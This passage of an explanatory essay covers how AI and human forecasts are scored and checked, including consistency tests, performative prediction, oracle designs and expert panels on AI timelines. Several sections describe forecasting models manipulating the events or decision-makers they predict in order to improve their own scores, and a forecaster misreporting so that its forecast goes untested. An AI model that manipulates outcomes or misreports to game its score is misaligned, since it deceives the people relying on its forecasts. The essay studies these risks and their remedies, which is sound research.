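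Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model's answers vary slightly around 10%. Under the Brier score, a slightly higher answer gains nine times as much when the event happens as it loses when the event doesn't. The event is nine times as likely not to happen, so the two effects cancel and the model stays at 10%. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Because the event usually doesn't happen, training then pushes the model towards 0%. Mantic leaves out the division, as do Chandak and colleagues.

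In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia had nine language models analyse their past forecasts and rewrite their own instructions, without further training. This did not make the models better forecasters.

All these projects test forecasts of events that have already resolved, mostly within months. Accuracy gradually declined for later events even over the four months of the OpenForecaster test. For forecasts of 2040, a developer needs some check that doesn't depend on the outcome.

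### Checking related forecasts against each other

A forecaster who gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election has made a mistake, whoever wins. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten automatic tests for such mistakes. A language model takes existing questions and writes related ones, the forecaster answers each separately, and a program checks whether the probabilities are consistent with each other.

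They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a question and its opposite, with probabilities a and b, the profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a + b = 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing the test. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by 10 points but give 0.057, because small errors matter more near 0% and 100%.

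Paleka and colleagues then asked whether consistent models were also accurate. They used eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any forecaster that did worse than always saying 50%. The table gives the correlation between the size of a forecaster's inconsistencies and its Brier score for some of the tests. A high positive number means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

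| Test | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is possible, given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same answer when the question is reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten tests together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

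The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 calculated from a small number of forecasters, so it probably overstates how well that test would work on new forecasters. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Error rates on a general exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below the correlations for all ten tests together.

The fifth test in the table is a version of the martingale rule, where B is the next piece of news. It was among the least informative tests. A forecaster can pass it, along with the tests on opposites and rewording, by always saying 50%.

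Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. Their program gets a model's forecasts on a question and a related one, then replaces both with the consistent probabilities a trader would use to bet against them. Because the corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent with others, the program can repeat the process on its own output. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it and 70% to a rewording of that. Correcting neighbouring pairs gives 55% and 65%, which still differ.

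Up to four rounds of correction made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent on the tests used for the corrections, but didn't reliably make them more accurate, or more consistent on other tests. Deciding which of several inconsistent forecasts is wrong takes more information than making them agree. The more successful method of Yuan, Alur and colleagues, described earlier, used the reasoning behind the forecasts.

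OpenForecaster shows that a model can also become a clearly better forecaster while becoming less consistent in some ways. Chandak and colleagues ran the ten tests before and after training, on questions about events up to 2028. Guaranteed trading profits fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the test for "A and B", but rose by 46% on the simplest test of logic, which compares forecasts for a question and its opposite. (The paper's main text gives an overall improvement of 44%, but its detailed results and the developers' own post, *OpenForecaster*, both give 15%.)

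### Do a model's successive forecasts drift?

The other kind of check follows one question over time. If a model's later forecasts move in a direction that its first forecast predicts, it has broken the martingale rule. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for this in the course of a model's written reasoning. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated how strongly it favoured "yes" at each step. They then fitted the line

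change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀ + error.

The score is β₁, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He et al. call belief entrenchment.

They tested six models with three kinds of instructions on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, which means that at each step a belief of 80% gained about 2 percentage points relative to a belief of 20%. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, the score was negative in 12 of 18 cases and was not significantly different from zero in any of them.

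Combinations with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. But even combinations with a score of zero were only slightly better than always saying 50%, and those with a score of 0.04 were worse, so it's hard to know whether the pattern would hold for good forecasters.

The positive scores may not show stubbornness either. A model that starts its reasoning cautiously and states the view it had all along only at the end would get a positive score without favouring its first opinion. The test can also mistake rational updating for overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the test and Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement and uncertainty to AI agents planning experiments, and identified a situation in which both would wrongly classify a rational agent as overreacting.

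The tests can show overreaction even when a forecaster responds to each piece of evidence correctly, if she starts with mistaken but reasonable beliefs. Suppose she gives 90% to some events and 10% to others, and all of them really have a 50% chance. As evidence arrives, her high forecasts will tend to fall and her low ones to rise, so the tests will show overreaction.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasters as the standard instead. They paired Metaculus questions with news headlines in 1,613 cases and compared how much a model and the Metaculus crowd changed their forecasts after the news. They conclude that models often move in the right direction but not far enough. The first part of that conclusion is too favorable to the models, because the best one agreed with the crowd on "up", "down" or "no change"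 only 35% of the time, and 49% when they asked it only for the direction, not for probabilities.

Showing the models all the news since the question opened didn't help, and neither did giving them the crowd's forecast. These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Still, a model that responds too weakly to news would work poorly in a self-forecast chain. Training would reward its August forecast for matching a September forecast that left out much of what happened in between.

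*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the chain. Kim and colleagues had language models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, and each model could see its previous answers. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues used temporal-difference learning without a final outcome to train the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which served as fixed targets.

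The training greatly reduced the drift and left the number of right answers about the same. Its effect on the probabilities depended on how many of the model's own sample answers the prompt included. With five, Llama 3.1 8B had a better Brier score on all three sets of questions than when it simply answered once, but with one, its score was better on one set and worse on the other two. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing drift makes a model agree with itself but doesn't guarantee good calibration. Their models also learned nothing new about the world between answers, whereas a model in Arun's chain would have a month of news to take into account.

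## When a forecast changes the outcome it predicts

Arun's chain works only if the forecasts have little effect on the event. The usual argument for proper scoring rules needs the same condition, because it treats the chance of the event as fixed while the forecaster decides what to report. If people act on her forecast, the chance depends on what she reports.

Computer scientists call a forecast performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. We can describe this effect with a function f. If a forecaster publishes a probability p, the event then has a chance f(p) of happening.

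### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

Suppose f(p) is the chance of an event after people have read a published forecast of p. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

Suppose investors read a forecast of whether an AI company will reach some milestone this year, and give the company more money when the forecast is higher. If the forecaster gives a probability of p, the milestone's chance becomes f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3p. That chance is 30% if she says 0%, and each extra 10 points in her forecast adds 3 points. The only fixed point, where her forecast equals the resulting chance, is 0.3/0.7, or about 42.9%.

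Other forecasts are self-defeating. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 40% chance if nobody expects it, and regulators take more precautions the higher the forecast, so that f(p) = 0.4 − 0.5p. If a forecaster works out the 40% in private and then publishes it, the chance drops to 20% and the forecast is wrong. The correct public forecast is 26.7%, where f(p) = p.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon showed that public predictions can be correct despite such reactions, which critics had thought impossible. They proved that a fixed point, where f(p) = p, exists if f is continuous and bounded. For a single probability, the proof is short. At p = 0, f(p) can't be below p, and at p = 1 it can't be above p. If f has no jumps, f(p) must therefore equal p somewhere from 0 to 1.

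If the chance of an event jumps when the forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays correct once people react to it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. The wave is certain to come unless they impose distancing, which always prevents it. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the wave, and a forecast of 50% or less lets it happen, so every forecast is wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, since people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. But if the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the officials' threshold is, the chance of a wave changes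 smoothly with the forecast from her point of view, and there is a correct forecast again.

There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, and

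f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published, so the forecaster can't use the evidence about the bank to choose between them.

Finding any fixed point requires knowing f. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out, about the 1954 proofs, that the forecaster must know how people will react and how far they will believe her. A correct forecast may therefore exist that no one can find.

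### Why a proper score stops rewarding honesty

Even a forecaster who knows f exactly has a reason to avoid the fixed point. Her expected Brier score is

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

As before, the sum is the uncertainty in the event plus the penalty for misreporting. Earlier, the forecaster could not control the uncertainty, but now she can reduce it by pushing the event's chance away from 50%, though she takes a small penalty for misreporting. The table shows this for the investors' example.

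| Published forecast | Chance after publication | Uncertainty | Penalty for misreporting | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 0.2379 | 0.0081 | 0.2460 |
| 37.5% | 41.3% | 0.2423 | 0.0014 | 0.2437 |
| 42.9% | 42.9% | 0.2449 | 0 | 0.2449 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.2500 |

The honest forecast is 42.9%, but she does best by reporting 37.5%, when the true chance is 41.3%.

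Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives a general formula for her error. If f is smooth and her best report is not 0% or 100%, then at that report

f(p) − p = f′(p) × (½ − p),

where f′(p) is the slope of f, or how many points the chance moves for each point in the forecast. In the investors' example this is 0.3 × 12.5, or 3.75 points. She reports honestly only if readers don't react or the report is exactly 50%. In the accident example the slope is −0.5 and her best report is 32.5%, although the chance is then only 23.8%. There the Brier score rewards her for exaggerating the danger.

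The bank-run example is more alarming because the forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing a run with 100% certainty, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6%. Her expected score is then 0.054 (lower is better), compared with 0.078 for the best low forecast, about 3%, and 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, some f has a single fixed point that is not the best report. They also show that for f drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of 0% or 100%. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random choices of f, the best report differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average (the square root of the summed squared differences).

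For yes-or-no questions, an organiser who knows the maximum slope of f can make the error as small as she likes by designing a special score, but that score penalises some mistakes far more heavily than others. In the investors' example, a score of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues use could limit the error to one point, but it would penalise small mistakes near 75% about three million times as heavily as those near 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with such a guarantee has this defect, and that no score can give the guarantee for questions with three or more outcomes.

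Boeken and colleagues propose removing the uncertainty from the score. If the same forecast applies on n occasions and the event happens on a fraction h of them, the forecaster's penalty is

(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (p − f(p))², which is smallest at a fixed point. The formula needs at least two occasions, so it doesn't apply to a one-off event such as the arrival of AGI.

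These distortions grow with the forecaster's influence. For one person among 1,700 on Metaculus, the slope is close to zero, so reporting her honest forecast is still very nearly her best strategy. The problem is more serious for an AI system that millions of people consult, or one that advises the few people who control the outcome.

It isn't clear that a language model would exploit its influence on the events it forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a model trained on historical text has never affected the events it predicted, so its training neither rewards nor punishes accounting for such effects. If it did choose forecasts for their expected score, it would tend to steer the world towards predictable outcomes, which are not generally good. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that a model might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected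 scores, or competition might favour models whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable.

### What repeated retraining converges to

Someone who doesn't know f can publish a forecast, see what happens, and adjust. Companies do something similar when they retrain a prediction model on recent data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants its model predicts are likely to default. The higher interest makes them more likely to default, so the bank's next model is trained on defaults that the previous one helped to cause.

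In the investors' example, retraining replaces each forecast with the chance it produced. Starting from 0%, the forecasts are 30%, 39%, 41.7% and 42.5%, and they approach the fixed point of 42.9%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The model's loss, the penalty it minimises in training, must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change.
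- The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- The data must not react too strongly. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the data may shift by at most ε, where ε is less than γ/β.

For a single probability and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the third condition requires the slope of f to stay between −1 and 1. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the fixed point by at least a constant factor, 0.3 in the investors' example.

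If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, people react to a threshold and the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In the bank-run example, the slope at 60% is about 1.2. A forecaster who starts at 59% will end up at 10%, and one who starts at 61% at 90%.

When retraining converges, it leads to honest forecasts, because the developer fits each new model to existing data rather than choosing it for the effect it will have. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market of many small traders also ends up near a fixed point, for much the same reason, provided the market pays according to the real outcome rather than its own price.

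The stable forecast can score badly. Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining converges to 50%, which is correct and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who always said 0% or always 100% would score 0.20, and the stable forecast has the worst expected score possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, and presents it as a reason to look for the model with the lowest loss instead. Minimizing loss makes sense when the loss measures real harm, such as unpaid loans, but the stable forecast is the better target when the aim is to inform readers.

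### Evidence that AI forecasts affect AI

Arun's story about AI companies describes how a forecast could do harm while being accurate. The companies had informally agreed to use the forecasting system to coordinate their release dates. When the system predicts that their rivals will speed up, each company reasons that slowing down alone would reduce its influence over how AI develops without making anyone safer, so they all speed up.

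Whether this could happen depends on the companies' motives. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic. Arun's companies are trackers, so a forecast of caution could also have come true. But if they would have sped up regardless of what they expected from each other, the forecast changed nothing. The forecast also has to give them new information, and one more prediction may not change the plans of companies that already watch each other closely.

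If the companies reacted like the depositors in the bank-run example, a system rewarded by the Brier score would get its best score by announcing that a race is certain. If the curve were reversed, it would score best by announcing that everyone will be cautious. Which announcement scores better depends on which outcome the companies' reactions make more certain, regardless of which is safer.

The story is hypothetical. The best-documented real case of an AI forecast reaching powerful readers is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. Marcus, a critic of the scenario, writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when one of its creators later moved to a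 longer timeline. Marcus says that "we have been building our world around a fantasy".

This is good evidence that officials paid attention. It doesn't show that the forecast changed anyone's decision, and Marcus's remark about building our world around it is an assertion.

Readers may also have reacted to a misreading of the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were later. Someone estimating f for this forecast would need to know what date readers took from it, and many probably took the year in the title.

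Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their scenario aims for accuracy and is not a recommendation. In July 2026, however, the group behind it published a separate proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, through measures that include slowing research and requiring more openness from AI companies. If governments adopt the proposal partly because the scenario worried them, the scenario's dates will turn out wrong, but this won't count against its authors' judgement. Anyone scoring the dates would have to estimate what would have happened without the scenario.

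Forecasts of early AGI could also bring it closer by attracting money and researchers. *AI 2027* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. But people who expect AGI soon have reason both to say so and to invest, so forecasts of early AGI and heavy investment would occur together even if the forecasts persuaded nobody. A company head's forecast is also partly a statement of the company's plans. A better test would be to show different forecasts to randomly chosen investors or officials and compare what they then did. Without such evidence, we don't know whether the slope of f for AI timelines is positive, because forecasts attract investment, or negative, because they prompt regulation.

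### Ways to limit the influence

The simplest remedy is to keep the forecast private, but then the public can't use or check it. Privacy also doesn't help if the few people who see the forecast control the outcome, as Arun's companies do. Another option is to forecast only the near future, so that no one has time to react. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid forecasters did this, but it rules out most of the questions people ask about AI.

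Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to publish most forecasts while rewarding only unpublished ones. A random device occasionally hides the AI's forecast from everyone. When that happens, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the AI using a proper scoring rule. If people do see the forecast, the AI gets no reward, however accurate it was. The AI therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

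One experiment tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its published forecasts were wrong. For a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast, it forecast 6 and the company made 7.8. The correct published forecast was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

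An investor would want the 10.5, but a warning is often more useful when it predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Regulators deciding whether to prevent an accident need to know that it has a 40% chance of happening if they do nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and argues that forecasts of risks should become self-negating prophecies.

The method has other drawbacks. The organiser must actually hide some forecasts, including ones that might have prevented a disaster, and she must keep a forecast about 2050 hidden until then. She can't ask a second AI the same question in the meantime, because the first would then be predicting a world where people had read the second one's answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a related problem for powerful models, which is that even if nobody reads a model's forecast, other AI systems may guess what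 it would have been and act on that. The paper concludes that one would probably have to ask about a world without powerful AI, which is of little use for predicting AI.

A third remedy is to forecast the outcome of each possible action. In the Covid example, "a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it" stays correct after the officials read it. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome in any other way once the action is fixed, so the actions must be specific. A forecast conditional on whether a government "regulates AI", for example, can still influence which rules the government chooses. In Arun's story, the outcome consists of the companies' own decisions, so conditioning on all of them would leave nothing to predict.

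Scoring creates a further difficulty, because nobody observes the results of actions not taken. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two safety policies a forecaster rates more likely to succeed, and their true chances are 50% and 25%. If she is honest, the government picks the first policy and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she falsely gives the first policy a 20% chance, the government picks the second, so her false forecast is never tested and her expected score improves to 0.19.

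The government could remove this incentive by choosing a policy at random, giving each one some chance and counting results from unlikely choices more heavily. It would then sometimes have to adopt a policy it believed to be bad. It could instead pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out, but it would first have to put a value on every outcome.

Hudson proposes using two forecasters and paying each the difference between her score and the other's. Making the world more predictable would then help both equally, so neither gains from it. The government picks the policy with the most favourable forecast from either of them. If one forecaster gives the better policy 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the government still picks it, and the dishonest forecaster loses. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the forecasts for the chosen action are honest and the decision-maker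 chooses the best action. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. In simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way became more accurate, while models trained on their own scores learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Nobody knows how well this would work for real policies, where forecasters have different information.

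The last remedy is to build a model that ignores its own influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this consequence-blindness and considers it attractive but hard to achieve. A forecast can affect events through its readers, through other AI systems that predict it, and by changing which questions people ask next. Developers don't know how to make a model disregard all of these effects, or how to check that it does. Such a model would have no reason to manipulate anyone, but its forecasts could still be wrong once people read them. For events that recur, retraining the model on what happened afterwards could fix this. Where several forecasts would be correct, as in the bank run, the one the model settled on would depend on its initial forecast.

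## Expert panels asked what experts will say about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large panels whose members forecast both AI and each other's views. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants predicted what the others thought at the time. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, members predict what the panel will say years later.

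### Predicting the other participants in 2022

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of them specialists in AI. Over four stages, they forecast risks to humanity, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. Hadshar explains that for dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Their reciprocal scores depended on how accurate those predictions were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) adds that the organisers tried out bonus payments for people who both predicted others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive reasons.

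Karger and colleagues had recommended this pairing earlier in 2022. It lets people compete for a prize without moving their own forecasts towards the crowd's.

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower forecasts of AI risk than the rest of their group. The table shows median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

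| Group | People | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | about 30 | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

The pattern also held for the other risks in the tournament. Hadshar suggests that if people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate in general, we should give their lower forecasts more weight.

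The pattern has other possible explanations. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their friends would say.

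The scoring may also have favoured people with low forecasts. Suppose an organiser scores guesses about the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% by squared distance, as in the 2020 study of pandemic policies. Someone who guesses 0% misses by 0.38 percentage points, while someone who guesses 10% misses by 9.62 points and gets a penalty about 640 times as large. If people base their guesses about others partly on their own opinions, those who think the risk is tiny will score well on such a question whether or not they understand anyone else.

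A score based on ratios would have the opposite problem, because very small probabilities can differ by factors of thousands. Estimates of such probabilities also depend heavily on how the organiser asks for them. In another survey by the Institute, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events. The effect is probably smaller for people who are used to working with probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this.

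### Why worried people expected others to worry

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants who were very concerned about AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This must account for some of the link between low forecasts and good reciprocal scores, since people with high forecasts lost points by guessing too high.

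Forecasters can overestimate others' forecasts even when they reason correctly. In the earlier example of the AI date, the forecaster who said 2056 made no error in reasoning, but her private evidence happened to be misleading, so her estimate of the others' average was more than 12 years too late.

That excuse is weaker here because participants had four months to find out what the others thought. They had incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on questions where no outcome would embarrass them soon. They note that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones.

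Two ordinary factors may also have contributed. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Someone who hears that worry from most of her friends may assume it is widespread. The discussions were also slow, so some participants may never have learned what the other side believed. One participant, commenting on the Institute's announcement, recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the details in the meantime.

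### How the same people did on AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Their shorter account, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

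| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes happened because language models improved faster than people expected in 2022, so we treat them as a single surprise. This gives a ratio of about 3 to 1 in the experts' favour, which is modest evidence that they understood AI better. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to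 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts in that field. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the experts were again further off. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

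Of the two groups, superforecasters were better at predicting other participants but worse at predicting AI progress. This compares only two groups, however, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other. A better test of whether skill at predicting peers goes with accuracy about AI would compare individuals' reciprocal scores with their accuracy on the AI questions, which the Institute's shorter account doesn't do.

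It does compare individuals' accuracy on all the resolved questions with their forecasts of long-run risk, and finds correlations close to zero. This counts slightly against using reciprocal scores to decide whom to believe about AI risk. People with good reciprocal scores gave lower risk forecasts, so if those scores were closely tied to accuracy, accurate people should have given lower forecasts too. But if both correlations were weak, the resulting one could be too small to detect reliably among 169 people. Two correlations of 0.3, for example, might produce one of only 0.09.

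However, Hadshar says that reciprocal scores do correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* gives a possible reason. A single outcome is partly luck, so a good forecaster can score badly on it. A crowd's combined forecast has less of this noise, so it may be a better standard for measuring skill. The paper uses a simulation to work out when this is true, and supports the method with a study of 894 people who forecast both outcomes and other people's forecasts.

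The argument requires the crowd's forecast to be close to the best available, and this crowd's forecasts on AI in 2022 were not. When a whole community underestimates something, a reciprocal score rewards people for making the same mistake. Suppose the organisers had scored the Olympiad question by closeness to the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who gave 2.3% would have had a perfect reciprocal score but a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible. Someone who gave 40% would have looked like a poor forecaster for three years.

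### A panel that will judge its own forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Institute's second and more ambitious panel. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies and 68 economists. The Institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy.

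Most questions have answers that don't depend on the panel. For instance, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The Institute settles broader questions by the panel's later opinion. One asks what percentage of the expert panel will agree, at the end of 2030, that various weaknesses are serious limitations of the best AI systems.

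Such questions require forecasters to predict who will still be on the panel. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. About 28% of the experts who joined had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the Institute invited, and 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjust their published averages for these differences. But forecasters have to consider who is actually on the panel, unless they know that the organisers will adjust the 2030 answer in a similar way.

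### What the 23% meant

One question in the first survey described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents predicted what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched AI's progress.

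On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, leaving 49% for the moderate scenario. Murphy and colleagues published these results in November 2025 and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the experts had predicted a share of votes rather than given a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could have a 90% chance of winning the election.

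The blogger titotal took up the argument and persuaded the Institute to change its report. According to the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. In December, titotal published a full explanation of the error.

An example adapted from titotal shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she expects 20% to say "rapid" anyway, because people will read the scenarios differently. Her average expectation for the panel's share is

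0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

This average is her best answer if the organiser scores her by squared error, because it minimises the expected squared error. Under absolute error, her best answer is the median, which is 20%. Raising her answer from 20% to 21% would increase her error by one percentage point in 77% of cases and reduce it by one point in the other 23%.

| What the survey might ask | Her best answer |
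|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (squared error) | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (absolute error) | 20% |

Her answers to the two questions are the same because, with three scenarios, one with 20% of the votes can't come first. They would differ if she thought the majority might be wrong. If she gave the panel a 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict either way, her answer would rise to 28%. An unreliable AI judge produces the same distortion.

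We can also infer what the experts believed about AI from the published 23%, if we assume that they understood the question, answered to minimize their expected squared error, and all had the same expectations about the voting.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
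| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The original wording was therefore right only if the experts expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, or if errors in the two directions happened to cancel out. Experts who were certain what AI would be able to do in 2030 could have given the same 23%, if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid progress.

The number is still a probability in one sense. Under squared error, an expert's best answer equals the chance that a panel member picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". This also solves a puzzle that Bouchard raised by imagining a question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree, because everyone can see an eruption, so under squared error the best forecast of the percentage is the probability of an eruption. Someone who gives an eruption a 49%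 chance should answer 49%, and someone who gives it 51% should answer 51%. Bouchard thought they should answer 0% and 100%, which is correct under absolute error.

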